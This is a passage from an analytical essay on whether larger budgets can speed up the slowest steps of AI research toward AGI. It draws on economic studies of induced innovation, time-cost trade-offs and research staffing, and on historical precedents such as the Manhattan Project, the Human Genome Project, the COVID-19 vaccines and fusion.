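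These cases support the redirection argument, because speeding up one step drew effort to the next. But in these cases, the people who saw the problem also had the skills to solve it. Rosenberg suggested that agriculture responded less well because farmers weren't trained to turn its problems into inventions, and many of those problems weren't solved until there were agricultural colleges and new specialists. He also thought most firms look for improvements that pay off fairly soon and fit their existing plant.

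He warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and most of his involve problems that somebody solved. One exception is the contest between armour and guns. Armourers knew exactly what they had to stop, but by 1588 a suit of armour could weigh over 100 pounds without the leg pieces, and by the mid-1600s infantry had largely given up armour.

The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar pattern in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply. He called a component that lags behind the rest of a growing system a "reverse salient", after the military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Thomas Edison's direct-current system, for example, could not carry power cheaply over long distances. The main solution was alternating current, which rival companies developed into a competing system. The problem was known and attracted effort,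 but Edison's company, which had the most invested in direct current, was badly placed to solve it.

Some obstacles in AI are as easy to see as the bicycle maker's slow drill. For example, engineers could measure how long chips sat idle during RL, and many developers switched to asynchronous training. It is much harder to know what to change when a model fails to learn on the job. Researchers disagree about the fix, so even a company that wants to pay for one has to guess which team to fund.

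### Do larger rewards change what people research?

Medicine provides better evidence, because the reward for a new drug can change for reasons unrelated to science. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the US population, which enlarge the market for some types of drug and shrink it for others. In their January 2004 draft, a 1% larger potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. The published estimate was about 4%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Price Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2004). When generics (copies of existing drugs) were included, the increase was 6%, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017).

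The economist David Popp found a weaker response in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which used US patents from 1970 to 1994. A 10% rise in energy prices led to about 3.5% more patenting of energy technologies in the long run, with over half the effect coming within five years. Popp also found that inventors responded more when they had better knowledge to build on.

Both studies show that money can change the direction of innovation. The size of the response differs about tenfold between them, so neither figure is a reliable guide to AI. The studies also count drugs that reached the market and patented inventions, rather than how much firms spend on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

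Basic research seems to respond much less. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied Medicare Part D, a US programme that began covering prescription drugs for older people in 2006. It enlarged the market for some drugs much more than for others. They found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade.

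If AI follows the same pattern, the prospect of huge profits will lead to many more improvements to existing models but not much more research into alternatives. AI might do better, because the leading AI companies both do research and sell products, whereas much biomedical research takes place in universities rather than in the companies that sell the drugs. A useful idea can also reach an AI product within months.

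### The price of a new topic

Funders also have to get researchers to change what they work on. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how much money this takes at the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Some of their competitions set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers looked at whether scientists were more likely to apply when their earlier work was closer to the topic.

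Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would change topic by 30% in return for about $4 million in expected funding. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a scientist with a one-in-five chance would need a grant of about $20 million. Scientists who won grants moved towards the funded topic and published more than those who lost, but both effects faded after four to five years.

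Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the high switching costs.

A leading AI company can afford these sums. Moving a thousand scientists at $4 million each would cost $4 billion, less than OpenAI's estimated spending on computing power for R&D in 2024. A company can also assign its employees to a new problem, while most academic scientists choose their own.

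But people who move may be less useful than their record suggests. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found, across millions of papers and patents, that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work. Part of this fall may come from researchers who change topic because their old work was going badly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the plan to hire large numbers of mathematicians, neurobiologists and philosophers to solve a problem in AI, since most of them would be moving far from their previous work.

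### When results take too long

Incentives can be weakest for the steps that take longest. The best evidence is *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), a study of clinical trials of cancer drugs from 1973 to 2011. A company usually has to show that patients live longer with its drug. This is quick to show if most patients would otherwise die soon, and slow if most would survive for years.

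A private company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for prostate cancer that had spread. The US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for an early form of the disease. If a company files a 20-year patent when a trial starts, it can sell the treatment without competition for 17 years after the shorter trial but only two years after the longer one.

The number of trials falls sharply as the wait grows:

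| Patients | Trials |
|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer, with very poor survival | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body | 11,923 |
| Localized cancer, about 70% alive after five years | 6,083 |
| Prevention of cancer | 523 |

Early cancers might get less research simply because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts survival. White blood cell counts can serve as the surrogate for leukaemias and lymphomas, so trials need not take longer when patients live longer. Among cancers with surrogate endpoints, research did not decline with longer survival. Patients seem to have benefited too. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs* (2015) explains that between 1973 and 2003 survival improved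 for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers. For other cancers, the gains were mostly among the deadliest.

Private companies also avoided long trials more than public funders did. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the study estimated that each year cut from the wait raises investment in research by 7% to 23%.

The total value of a success matters less to a company than how much the company can earn from it, and how soon. Budish and colleagues cite an estimate that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion, yet when they wrote, no drug to prevent lung cancer had ever been approved. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent other cancers, and all six relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

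AI companies do not face 18-year trials, and they rely much less on patents. They already pay for training runs that last months, so waits of months do not deter them. The comparison fits a research programme that might take ten years to show whether it works. To investors who want a 20% annual return, $10 billion is worth $6.9 billion today if it arrives in two years, but only $1.6 billion if it arrives in ten.

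Such a programme is an even worse investment for a company that is confident in the existing route to AGI. Suppose the company sees a 50% chance that its current methods will reach AGI within five years, which would make the ten-year alternative worthless. The alternative is then worth only $0.8 billion to it. Companies that believe the fast forecasts have the least reason to fund a slow alternative, and if those forecasts are wrong, work on the blocker will have started late.

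A good early measurement could let investors see results sooner in AI, as white blood cell counts did in leukaemia. If a test could show within weeks whether a small model had begun to learn on the job, investors would not have to wait for a full-size one. But a poor test would draw money to methods that pass it without producing models that learn on the job.

### Ideas that rivals can copy

Firms find it hard to capture the full value of their scientific discoveries, and Myers gives this as the reason governments fund most basic research. Suppose a project costs $2 billion and has a 15% chance of producing an idea worth $20 billion to AI companies as a whole. The expected benefit is $3 billion, so the project is worth doing. But if rivals copy the idea and the company that found it keeps only a quarter of the value, that company's expected benefit is $0.75 billion, which is less than the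 project costs.

A company has a reason to buy chips rather than search for new ideas, even when the search would do more for the field, because rivals can use its ideas but not its chips. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Companies can protect an idea by keeping it secret, and many now do. Secrecy makes the search for ideas more profitable but prevents other laboratories from building on the results. In a close race, a lead of a few months may also be very valuable, which can make companies spend more on research than they would if they shared the benefits.

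The potential payoff weakens this objection to the redirection argument. If the last idea needed for AGI were worth $50 trillion, a company that kept 1% of the value would still receive $500 billion. But for that payoff to motivate the company, it has to know that the idea is the last one needed. An idea that solves one of several remaining problems may earn the company little until someone solves the others.

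### Where the AI money goes

A sceptic in the online debate about RL claimed that very little AI investment goes to fundamental research, and that almost all the money pays for incremental R&D, training runs, data centres and the other costs of selling language models. The sceptic is probably right about the shares, since most of the nearly $1 trillion a year in AI capital spending goes to chips and the buildings that house them.

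However, the share is weak evidence of whether the research is short of money, because chips cost so much more than people. A thousand researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, or about 0.1% of that capital spending. Final training runs also seem to take only a minority of R&D computing budgets, which leaves computing power for exploratory work. No leading company publishes how it splits the rest between improving its current methods and looking for different ones.

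Two other kinds of spending show companies responding to shortages they can see. Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces and scored tasks used to train models. That money would pay for new environments. Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Such offers mostly move the same few people between laboratories, although they may eventually attract more people to the field.

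Investors have also backed laboratories that have different plans. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year and said its first product would be superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who left Meta because he doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for AMI Labs, which develops models that learn how the physical world behaves. Together these sums are only about 0.4% of a year's capital spending on AI, but if the laboratories spent none of it on chips, they could pay a thousand researchers $1 million a year for four years.

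This is strong evidence against the idea that no one will fund an alternative to language models. However, the money went to famous researchers, so it shows only that investors will back people they trust. In another online discussion, one participant argued that a boom as lucrative as AI attracts many investors who cannot judge the research. A critic replied that most R&D has such investors. He conceded that AI might attract unusually many, but doubted that this would change forecasts much.

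### AI's pull on the choice of problem

AI can also draw researchers away from the slow step. A company benefits when someone finds its worst obstacle, but each researcher gains from finishing projects. AI helps most with projects that have plenty of data and a quick way to check the result. A researcher who spends two years on an unclear problem may have nothing to show, while a colleague with coding agents completes dozens of experiments.

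Something like this appears to be happening in science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics across the work as a whole, and tended to move research towards areas with plenty of data.

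The narrowing is modest, and AI users may have more papers and citations partly because successful scientists adopt AI sooner. Most of the data also come from older kinds of AI that find patterns in scientific measurements. Coding agents and chatbots may help with a wider range of topics.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science*, expect AI to make science's existing problems worse. They note that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by their reading, stayed constant or slowed. Universities reward researchers for papers because papers are easy to count, and the growing number of them makes it harder for an unusual idea to get noticed. In their view, funders and AI companies are trying to produce research faster without understanding what holds back progress, like a government that adds lanes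 to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to AI companies, which earn money from better models and not from papers. They say that science reacts to technological shocks less well than markets do. But if a company judges its researchers by the number of experiments they complete or by quick gains on benchmarks, the researchers have good reason to avoid the slow step, even when managers want somebody to work on it.

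## When does more money shorten a research step?

Even a company that has identified the slow step, wants to solve it and has plenty of money may save very little time by spending more. How much time it saves depends on how well researchers understand the step, how much of the work can be done in parallel, and whether enough people can do it.

### The surface area of a problem

Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a budget helps only when someone knows how to spend it. In their example, the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had an atomic bomb by 1935. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on, such as separating isotopes and designing explosive lenses.

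Levin and Maas say that such a problem has a large "surface area", meaning that many people can usefully work on it at the same time. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical breakthroughs by a few exceptional thinkers, and hiring thousands of extra PhDs would probably not speed those up. According to Levin and Maas, money buys speed more easily under these conditions:

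- Researchers can list the sub-problems that would together produce AGI if they solved them all.
- They know roughly how much performance improves with more chips, data or training time.
- Progress depends more on things like hardware, which money can buy in any quantity, than on discoveries.
- There are several possible ways past each obstacle, and separate teams can try them at once.
- Trials give results quickly.

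The waits in reinforcement learning met nearly all of these conditions, but getting a model to learn on the job meets few of them. For instance, nobody knows how much another thousand chips would help solve the problem.

### Three scenarios for AGI

Levin and Maas use the word "runway" for a period in which a huge, urgent project could reach AGI within a few years. Their models are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, or something like $80 billion a year at the time of writing. They describe three possibilities:

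- **The runway is still ahead.** Researchers need to make more basic discoveries before a huge project could succeed. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely.
- **The field is already on the runway.** The necessary breakthroughs have happened, and what remains is mostly a matter of adding computing power and data to existing methods.
- **There will be no runway.** One final discovery, which costs almost nothing to put into practice, suddenly turns existing systems into AGI.

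The redirection argument works best if the field is already on the runway. If the runway is still ahead, money can pay for basic research but may not speed it up much, which favours the delay argument. If there will be no runway, a large budget never helps much, but AGI won't necessarily be late, because the last discovery could come next year or in forty years.

Levin and Maas thought it would be surprising if there were no runway, because the most comparable projects, including the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, all needed large-scale engineering. This argument is weak because their list consisted of large engineering projects, so it left out any discovery that didn't need one.

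They also argued that technology companies would have invested far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach. In 2020, five of these companies each had R&D budgets above $10 billion, but no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They also thought that private companies could not afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Neither observation about funding still holds. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is many times larger than a few billion dollars, and capital spending on AI is more than ten times the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas had in mind. They wrote that a sudden, vast increase in a laboratory's funding would probably mean it had found productive ways to use the money. By that test, there is now stronger evidence that the field is already on the runway.

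The test is less informative than it was in 2020, because AI companies now have paying customers. A company that expected no AGI for thirty years might still buy chips to serve those customers and to train a slightly better model than its rivals. Funders can also be wrong about how much they understand. Levin and Maas mention a US defence programme that spent about $100 million a year on AI from 1983 to 1993, when researchers had only a primitive idea of what AGI would require.

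### Ten times as many researchers

Economists often describe the effect of extra researchers with an exponent, λ, the returns to parallel effort. If a laboratory multiplies the number of researchers on a problem by N, then:

speed of research = old speed × N^λ

At λ = 1, ten times as many researchers do the work ten times as fast, while at λ = 0, adding researchers doesn't speed it up at all. Values in between allow for duplicated work, time spent on coordination, and recruits who are less able than existing researchers. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers do the work about 3.2 times as fast.

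In the ten-year example, AI cuts six years of work to about seven months but does not speed up the four-year blocker, so AGI arrives after 4.6 years. If more money pays for ten times as many researchers on the blocker, and λ = 0.5, they finish it in about 1.3 years and AGI arrives after about 1.9 years.

This assumes that people can divide all four years of work among themselves. Suppose instead that two of those years are spent waiting, for example on a series of training runs that each depend on the one before. The researchers then cut the other two years to about 0.6, but the waiting still takes two years, and AGI arrives after about 3.2 years.

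| λ | AGI arrives after, if people can share all the work | AGI arrives after, if two years are waiting | Researchers needed to do the work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 2.8 years | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 100 times as many |
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 3.7 years | 10,000 times as many |

A forecast that assumed a tenfold speedup of everything would put AGI one year away. At λ = 0.5, the company would need 100 times as many researchers on the blocker to meet that date. If two of the four years are spent waiting, AGI would take at least 2.6 years, no matter how many researchers the company added.

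The waiting therefore matters more than the exact value of λ, which nobody knows for the steps in dispute. It would be a mistake to apply to them the implausibly high value of 1.40 that Chan, Winter and colleagues used for AI, because it comes from fields where researchers were already making steady progress.

### What it costs to hurry

At λ = 0.5, halving the time to finish the shared work takes four times as many researchers for half as long, so the total cost doubles. The next halving doubles it again. Economists call this the time-cost trade-off, and it can arise even when extra people don't get in one another's way.

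Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that uncertainty is enough to create a tradeoff between time and cost. Suppose a team has ten ideas for solving a problem, each with an independent 20% chance of working, and each idea takes one period to test. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the team tests all ten at once, it has its answer after one period but pays for ten tests. If it tests them one at a time, it can stop at the first success and save the cost of the rest.

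The table applies Scherer's formulas to this example. The times and costs are averages, counted up to the period when an idea works or the last one fails.

| Ideas tested at once | Average time in periods | Average number of tests paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Testing two ideas at once instead of one saves two periods and adds half the cost of a test. Testing ten at once instead of five saves a third of a period and adds more than three times the cost of a test. Scherer concluded that the more a solution is worth, the more ideas are worth testing at once. This supports the redirection argument, because AGI's potential value would justify paying for all ten tests even to save a few months.

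However, the average time can't fall below one period, the length of a single test. This limit hardly matters when a test takes a week, but it does when a test is a two-year research programme. The model also assumes that researchers already have ten ideas to test. And if each failure shows them how to design a better test, running all the tests at once loses that benefit, which Scherer recognized as an advantage of working in sequence.

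Sometimes the faster plan is also cheaper. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts the economist Richard Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the plane takes $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the plane takes $90 million and 58 months on average. Building two prototypes side by side raises the chance of finding a good design to 64%, so the averages fall to $88 million and about 51 months.

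Nelson had compared only plans to build all the prototypes at once. Scherer pointed out that the air force could build one, scrap it if the design was poor, and try again, up to three times. That would cost only $80.4 million on average but take almost 66 months, so saving time costs money after all. AI laboratories face a similar choice when they run small tests before an expensive training run. Paying for extra tests is a good way to save time if they cost little compared with the run and predict its result well.

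These are calculations, and real projects can't be repeated at different speeds to check them. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, came closer to a check by studying 29 new products. They examined what determines how sharply costs rise when a firm hurries, and how far firms run the stages of a project in parallel. But they relied on managers' own estimates to calculate how fast each project should have gone. Firms developing products also usually know what they are trying to make. A search for a missing idea could have a very different trade-off, or one that no manager could estimate.

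### Hiring takes time and raises pay

Extra people can even slow a project down at first. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. The number of pairs who may need to talk to each other also grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

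Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and he based it on experience and reasoning rather than a controlled study. It applies best to a project that is close to its deadline and hard to divide. On a four-year blocker, people who are hired early and need six months of training still have most of the project left to work on. A company that waits until the blocker is the only step left, and then hires in a hurry, is in much the same situation Brooks described.

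A tenfold budget also does not buy ten times as many researchers if their pay goes up. Most R&D spending pays for salaries, and the number of scientists can't grow quickly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used US survey data on wages and found that government R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces could be 30% to 50% too high.

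Suppose the budget for the four-year blocker rises tenfold and researchers' pay triples. The company can then afford only 3.3 times as many researchers. At λ = 0.5, they finish the blocker in about 2.2 years, compared with 1.3 if pay had not risen, and AGI arrives after about 2.8 years. Pay may rise even more sharply with spending in AI than it did in Goolsbee's data, because so few people have led frontier research. High pay does attract students to a field over time, but a new PhD student takes years to become useful, and the fast forecasts put AGI only a few years away.

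Congress roughly doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion, and then stopped increasing it. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused serious problems in the market for researchers. Universities had expanded and taken on more people, who then had to compete for a budget that was no longer growing. The extra money had also done little to make scientific careers more attractive to young people.

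Freeman and Van Reenen's study is about careers and funding, so it doesn't show how much sooner any medical discovery came. The institutes were also supporting thousands of separate projects, while an AI company would be trying to solve one problem. The study's results still suggest that a research field copes badly with a sudden doubling of its funding, and the redirection argument often assumes much more than a doubling.

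Companies can avoid some of these problems on steps where AI does part of the work. But AI speeds up blockers very little, so companies most need to hire people for those steps.

### When nobody knows what is missing

The calculations so far assume that researchers know what work to do. The hardest case for the redirection argument is when they know only that current systems lack something.

Yarrow Bouchard, who rejected the comparison between RL and the Manhattan Project, tries to say what is missing. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems:

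- **Hierarchical planning:** dividing a task into smaller tasks that divide further. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat.
- **Continual learning:** learning all the time, as people do, instead of stopping when training ends.
- **Learning from video:** text comes in words that a model can predict one at a time, but video has no such natural unit.
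- **Data efficiency:** learning from a few examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 971,000 human games and the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to play the video game StarCraft II at the highest level.
- **Generalization:** coping with situations unlike those in the training data.
- **Reliability:** being right 99.999% of the time at tasks where people are.

She argues that large language models have made no progress on any of the six, and that AGI will take as long as solving them takes. As in the debate about RL, she thinks nobody can predict how long that will be, whatever the budget.

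In the discussion under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a reader objected that "no progress" was too strong, since OpenAI's o3 had matched people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Bouchard replied that a person who climbs a tree is closer to the Moon but no closer to getting there. She also found the result less impressive because o3 had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The reader answered that o3 had to settle on a single answer from those attempts, and that GPT-3 would have failed even with a trillion attempts.

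The reader was right that this is some progress. Whether it is progress towards AGI depends on whether current methods lead there, and the comparison with the Moon assumes an answer to that disputed question. Bouchard's list also doesn't prove that all six problems must be solved before AI can do most AI research. Models that have solved none of them, by her account, already complete a substantial part of Anthropic's R&D work.

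Bouchard's forecast is hard to reconcile with her argument about unpredictability. She puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at "much less than 0.01%". Multiplying the chances of several necessary steps can produce a figure that low. If each of the six problems had about a 22% chance of being solved within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of solving all six would be about 0.01%. But they are probably far from independent, because one new way of learning could improve data efficiency, generalization and reliability together. If one idea solved all six, the chance would be 22%. Someone who believes that the timing of ideas is unknowable has little basis for choosing between these figures.

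### Many bets

Supporters of the redirection argument can reply that a funder doesn't need to know which idea will work. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million a year for five years and has a 2% chance of finding what is missing. A hundred such programmes would cost $50 billion, about as much as OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Scherer notes that even in the Manhattan Project, the ranking of the different routes to the bomb's fuel by how promising they looked changed several times.

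The reply shows that money can help even when nobody can say which idea will work. But we can't use it to predict a date, because the 2% is invented. If each programme's real chance were 0.02%, the same hundred programmes would together have only a 2% chance of success. Bouchard is therefore right that we can't predict from the size of the budget when the idea will come, although a larger budget should still bring it sooner on average.

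The bets may also not be independent, because most people who could lead such a programme learned the same methods and read the same papers. Scherer warned that when one organization pursues several approaches at once, they tend to follow a narrow line that its leading professionals favour. He thought the US Air Force had made this mistake in its early work on protecting missiles from the heat of re-entry.

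Suppose that all hundred programmes depend on the assumption that AGI can be developed from a language model, and that there is a 50% chance that this is wrong. Each programme has a 4% chance of success if the assumption is right and none if it is wrong, which keeps its overall chance at 2%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 49% instead of 87%. Adding nine hundred more programmes of the same kind would raise it only to 50%.

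Varying the programmes' assumptions helps more here than adding programmes. If fifty of the programmes started from a different assumption that also had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of success would rise to 68% at the same cost. This is the best argument for the forum commenter's plan to hire researchers in every plausibly relevant field. Mathematicians and neurobiologists who move into AI may do worse work at first, but they are less likely to share the assumptions of people who have spent their careers on language models.

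Investors have already funded some variety in AI research, for example by backing Yann LeCun's laboratory. It is harder to tell whether they have funded enough, because two programmes can look very different and still depend on the same mistaken assumption, for instance that a system can learn everything it needs before deployment.

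## What happened to research bottlenecks in other fields?

In the debate about RL, the forum user MattJ asked whether fusion power or the Manhattan Project was the better precedent. People who argue about research bottlenecks also often cite the Human Genome Project, the COVID-19 vaccines and the "war on cancer" that the United States began in 1971. Three of these five efforts reached their main goal, while fusion and cancer research have made progress for more than fifty years without reaching theirs.

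| Effort | Main obstacle | Understood at the start? | Spending | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Producing bomb fuel and designing a bomb | Mostly | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | 3.5 years from go-ahead to first test |
| Human Genome Project | Reading 3 billion letters of DNA with slow machines | Yes | $5.4 billion (2012 dollars) | 13 years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Testing and manufacturing | Yes | About $13 billion from the US government by the end of 2020 | 11 months from the virus's genetic code to public use |
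| Controlled fusion | Getting more energy out of very hot fuel than a power plant uses | Partly | Just under $24 billion projected for one reactor, ITER | Over 70 years, unfinished |
| War on cancer | Unknown causes of many different diseases | No | About $7 billion a year by 2023 at the National Cancer Institute alone | Since 1971, unfinished |

In these five cases, how well researchers understood the obstacle at the start predicts the outcome better than budget size. But five is a small sample, and it is easy to say that people understood a problem once we know they solved it.

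### The atomic bomb

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the project tested one in July 1945. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress, puts the cost at $2.2 billion in the money of the time. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, so the bomb cost roughly 15 times as much as planned. The overrun did not stop the project, because congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially unlimited funding in February 1944, without knowing what it was for.

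Some of the money paid for insurance, because the army built huge plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium.

The project also overcame an obstacle that its leaders had not expected. In 1944, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium from the production reactors would go off too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. In August, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized the laboratory around a different design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The new design worked eleven months later. This supports the redirection argument, but a small group had been working on that design since 1943, so Oppenheimer already had a promising alternative to move people to.

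Stine contrasts the Manhattan Project with US energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. The energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, which is over five times the Manhattan Project's total cost but less per year. It also had several goals that sometimes conflicted, because new technologies had to reduce pollution and still be cheap enough to sell. The army needed only a bomb that worked, at almost any price.

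AGI falls somewhere between the two. The first AGI could be very expensive to run and still be worth building. But unlike the army, a company can't use a single test to confirm that it has succeeded, and people don't even agree on what would count as success.

### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA, or read the order of its chemical letters. Many scientists doubted the plan when it began in 1990, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Congress expected the project to cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and to finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion. The table gives a later estimate by the research firm Battelle, which NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* quotes in 2012 dollars.

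Money could speed up DNA sequencing because laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time. But sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of the Human Genome Project's budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page for the project. The rest paid for work such as developing new technology, creating computer methods for analysing genomes, and studying mice, flies and yeast.

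The yearly figures help separate the effect of money from the effect of better machines. US funding rose 19% between 1998 and 2000, from $304 million to $361 million. During about fifteen months in 1999 and 2000, the share of the genome that the project had sequenced, at least in draft, rose from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths, too large an increase for a 19% larger budget to explain. A new generation of automated machines had come on the market in 1998, and the project had begun concentrating work in a few large centres, partly because a private company, Celera, was racing to finish first.

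This comparison is rough, because the US figures cover much more than sequencing and leave out other countries' spending. The project's money paid for the machines and for some of the research that made sequencing faster, so a good part of its effect came through better tools.

More of the same machines would not have been enough to finish sequencing the human genome. The 2003 sequence covered over 90% of the genome, which was as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* fact sheet. Much of the rest consists of long repeats, and researchers couldn't tell where the short pieces of DNA read by those machines belonged. They published the missing 8% in 2022, after new machines made it possible to read much longer pieces.

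The project could finish early because its goals did not require those last stretches. AI companies can likewise leave a blocker unsolved only if AGI can be built without solving it. Otherwise, they have to wait for an equivalent of the new machines or invent one.

### Vaccines in eleven months

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes for Congress. Scientists in China published the genetic code of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the first Americans outside a trial received a vaccine on December 14.

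GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how vaccine companies saved time. They combined some phases of their clinical trials or ran them side by side, and some did animal studies at the same time as trials in people. Most began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccine worked. In some cases the government carried the financial risk of a failed trial. Where they could, companies also reused data from other vaccines built with the same technology.

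The vaccine companies still did some steps in sequence. Each gathered safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting a large trial. For the first two vaccines, volunteers had to wait three or four weeks between doses, and the companies then monitored them for side effects for about two months.

The companies also had to wait for infections. In a large vaccine trial, some volunteers receive a placebo, and the company compares how many people in each group fall ill. Extra volunteers shorten this wait but not the others. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections, nearly all of which will occur in the placebo group, and one person in a thousand in that group falls ill each week. A placebo group of 15,000 would produce enough infections in ten weeks, and a group of 30,000 would do so in five. But the company can start counting only when the second dose has taken effect, say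 five weeks after the first. Doubling the trial therefore cuts the total from 15 weeks to ten, and a trial of any size would take more than five. The real trials produced results sooner because infections surged in autumn 2020, which more funding could not have caused.

Most of the research was also done before those eleven months. The first two vaccines used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein of the virus. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a chemical change that weakens the body's reaction to laboratory-made RNA. By 2017, researchers working on a related virus had found how to hold the key protein in the right shape. As a result, the American company Moderna could settle on its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic code.

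The vaccine took 15 years if we count from 2005. The emergency money sped up the steps after the main discoveries. This is strong evidence that a rich sponsor can overlap known steps, but it is little help in estimating how fast money can produce a new discovery.

Solving one bottleneck soon exposed another. Staff at one manufacturing site told GAO that supplies that normally arrived within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. Companies also lacked factories and trained staff. By the end of January 2021, they had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses the programme aimed for. AI companies face a similar problem when they try to buy more memory and chip packaging than suppliers can make.

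Ordinary medical research has many other waits that have nothing to do with biology. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months and that ethical approvals and data agreements can take many more months. He describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data within 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

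Blekhman uses the example to argue that the speedup did not come from AI itself. The example also supports the redirection argument, because a company found the slow steps around its AI and spent money on them. However, the 24-hour figure is the company's own claim, and it can't apply to a disease that appears only when the mice grow old.

### Is fusion slow only because it was underfunded?

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually in fuel heated to more than 100 million degrees. Governments have funded research on it since the early 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Some supporters say a lack of money is the only reason.

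People who blame fusion's slow progress on a lack of money usually cite a plan that US energy officials published in 1976, which set out five levels of funding. The officials projected that a demonstration power plant would be running by 1990 at the highest level, but warned that there might never be a practical one at the lowest. Funding grew for a few years, then fell, and eventually dropped below the lowest level in the plan.

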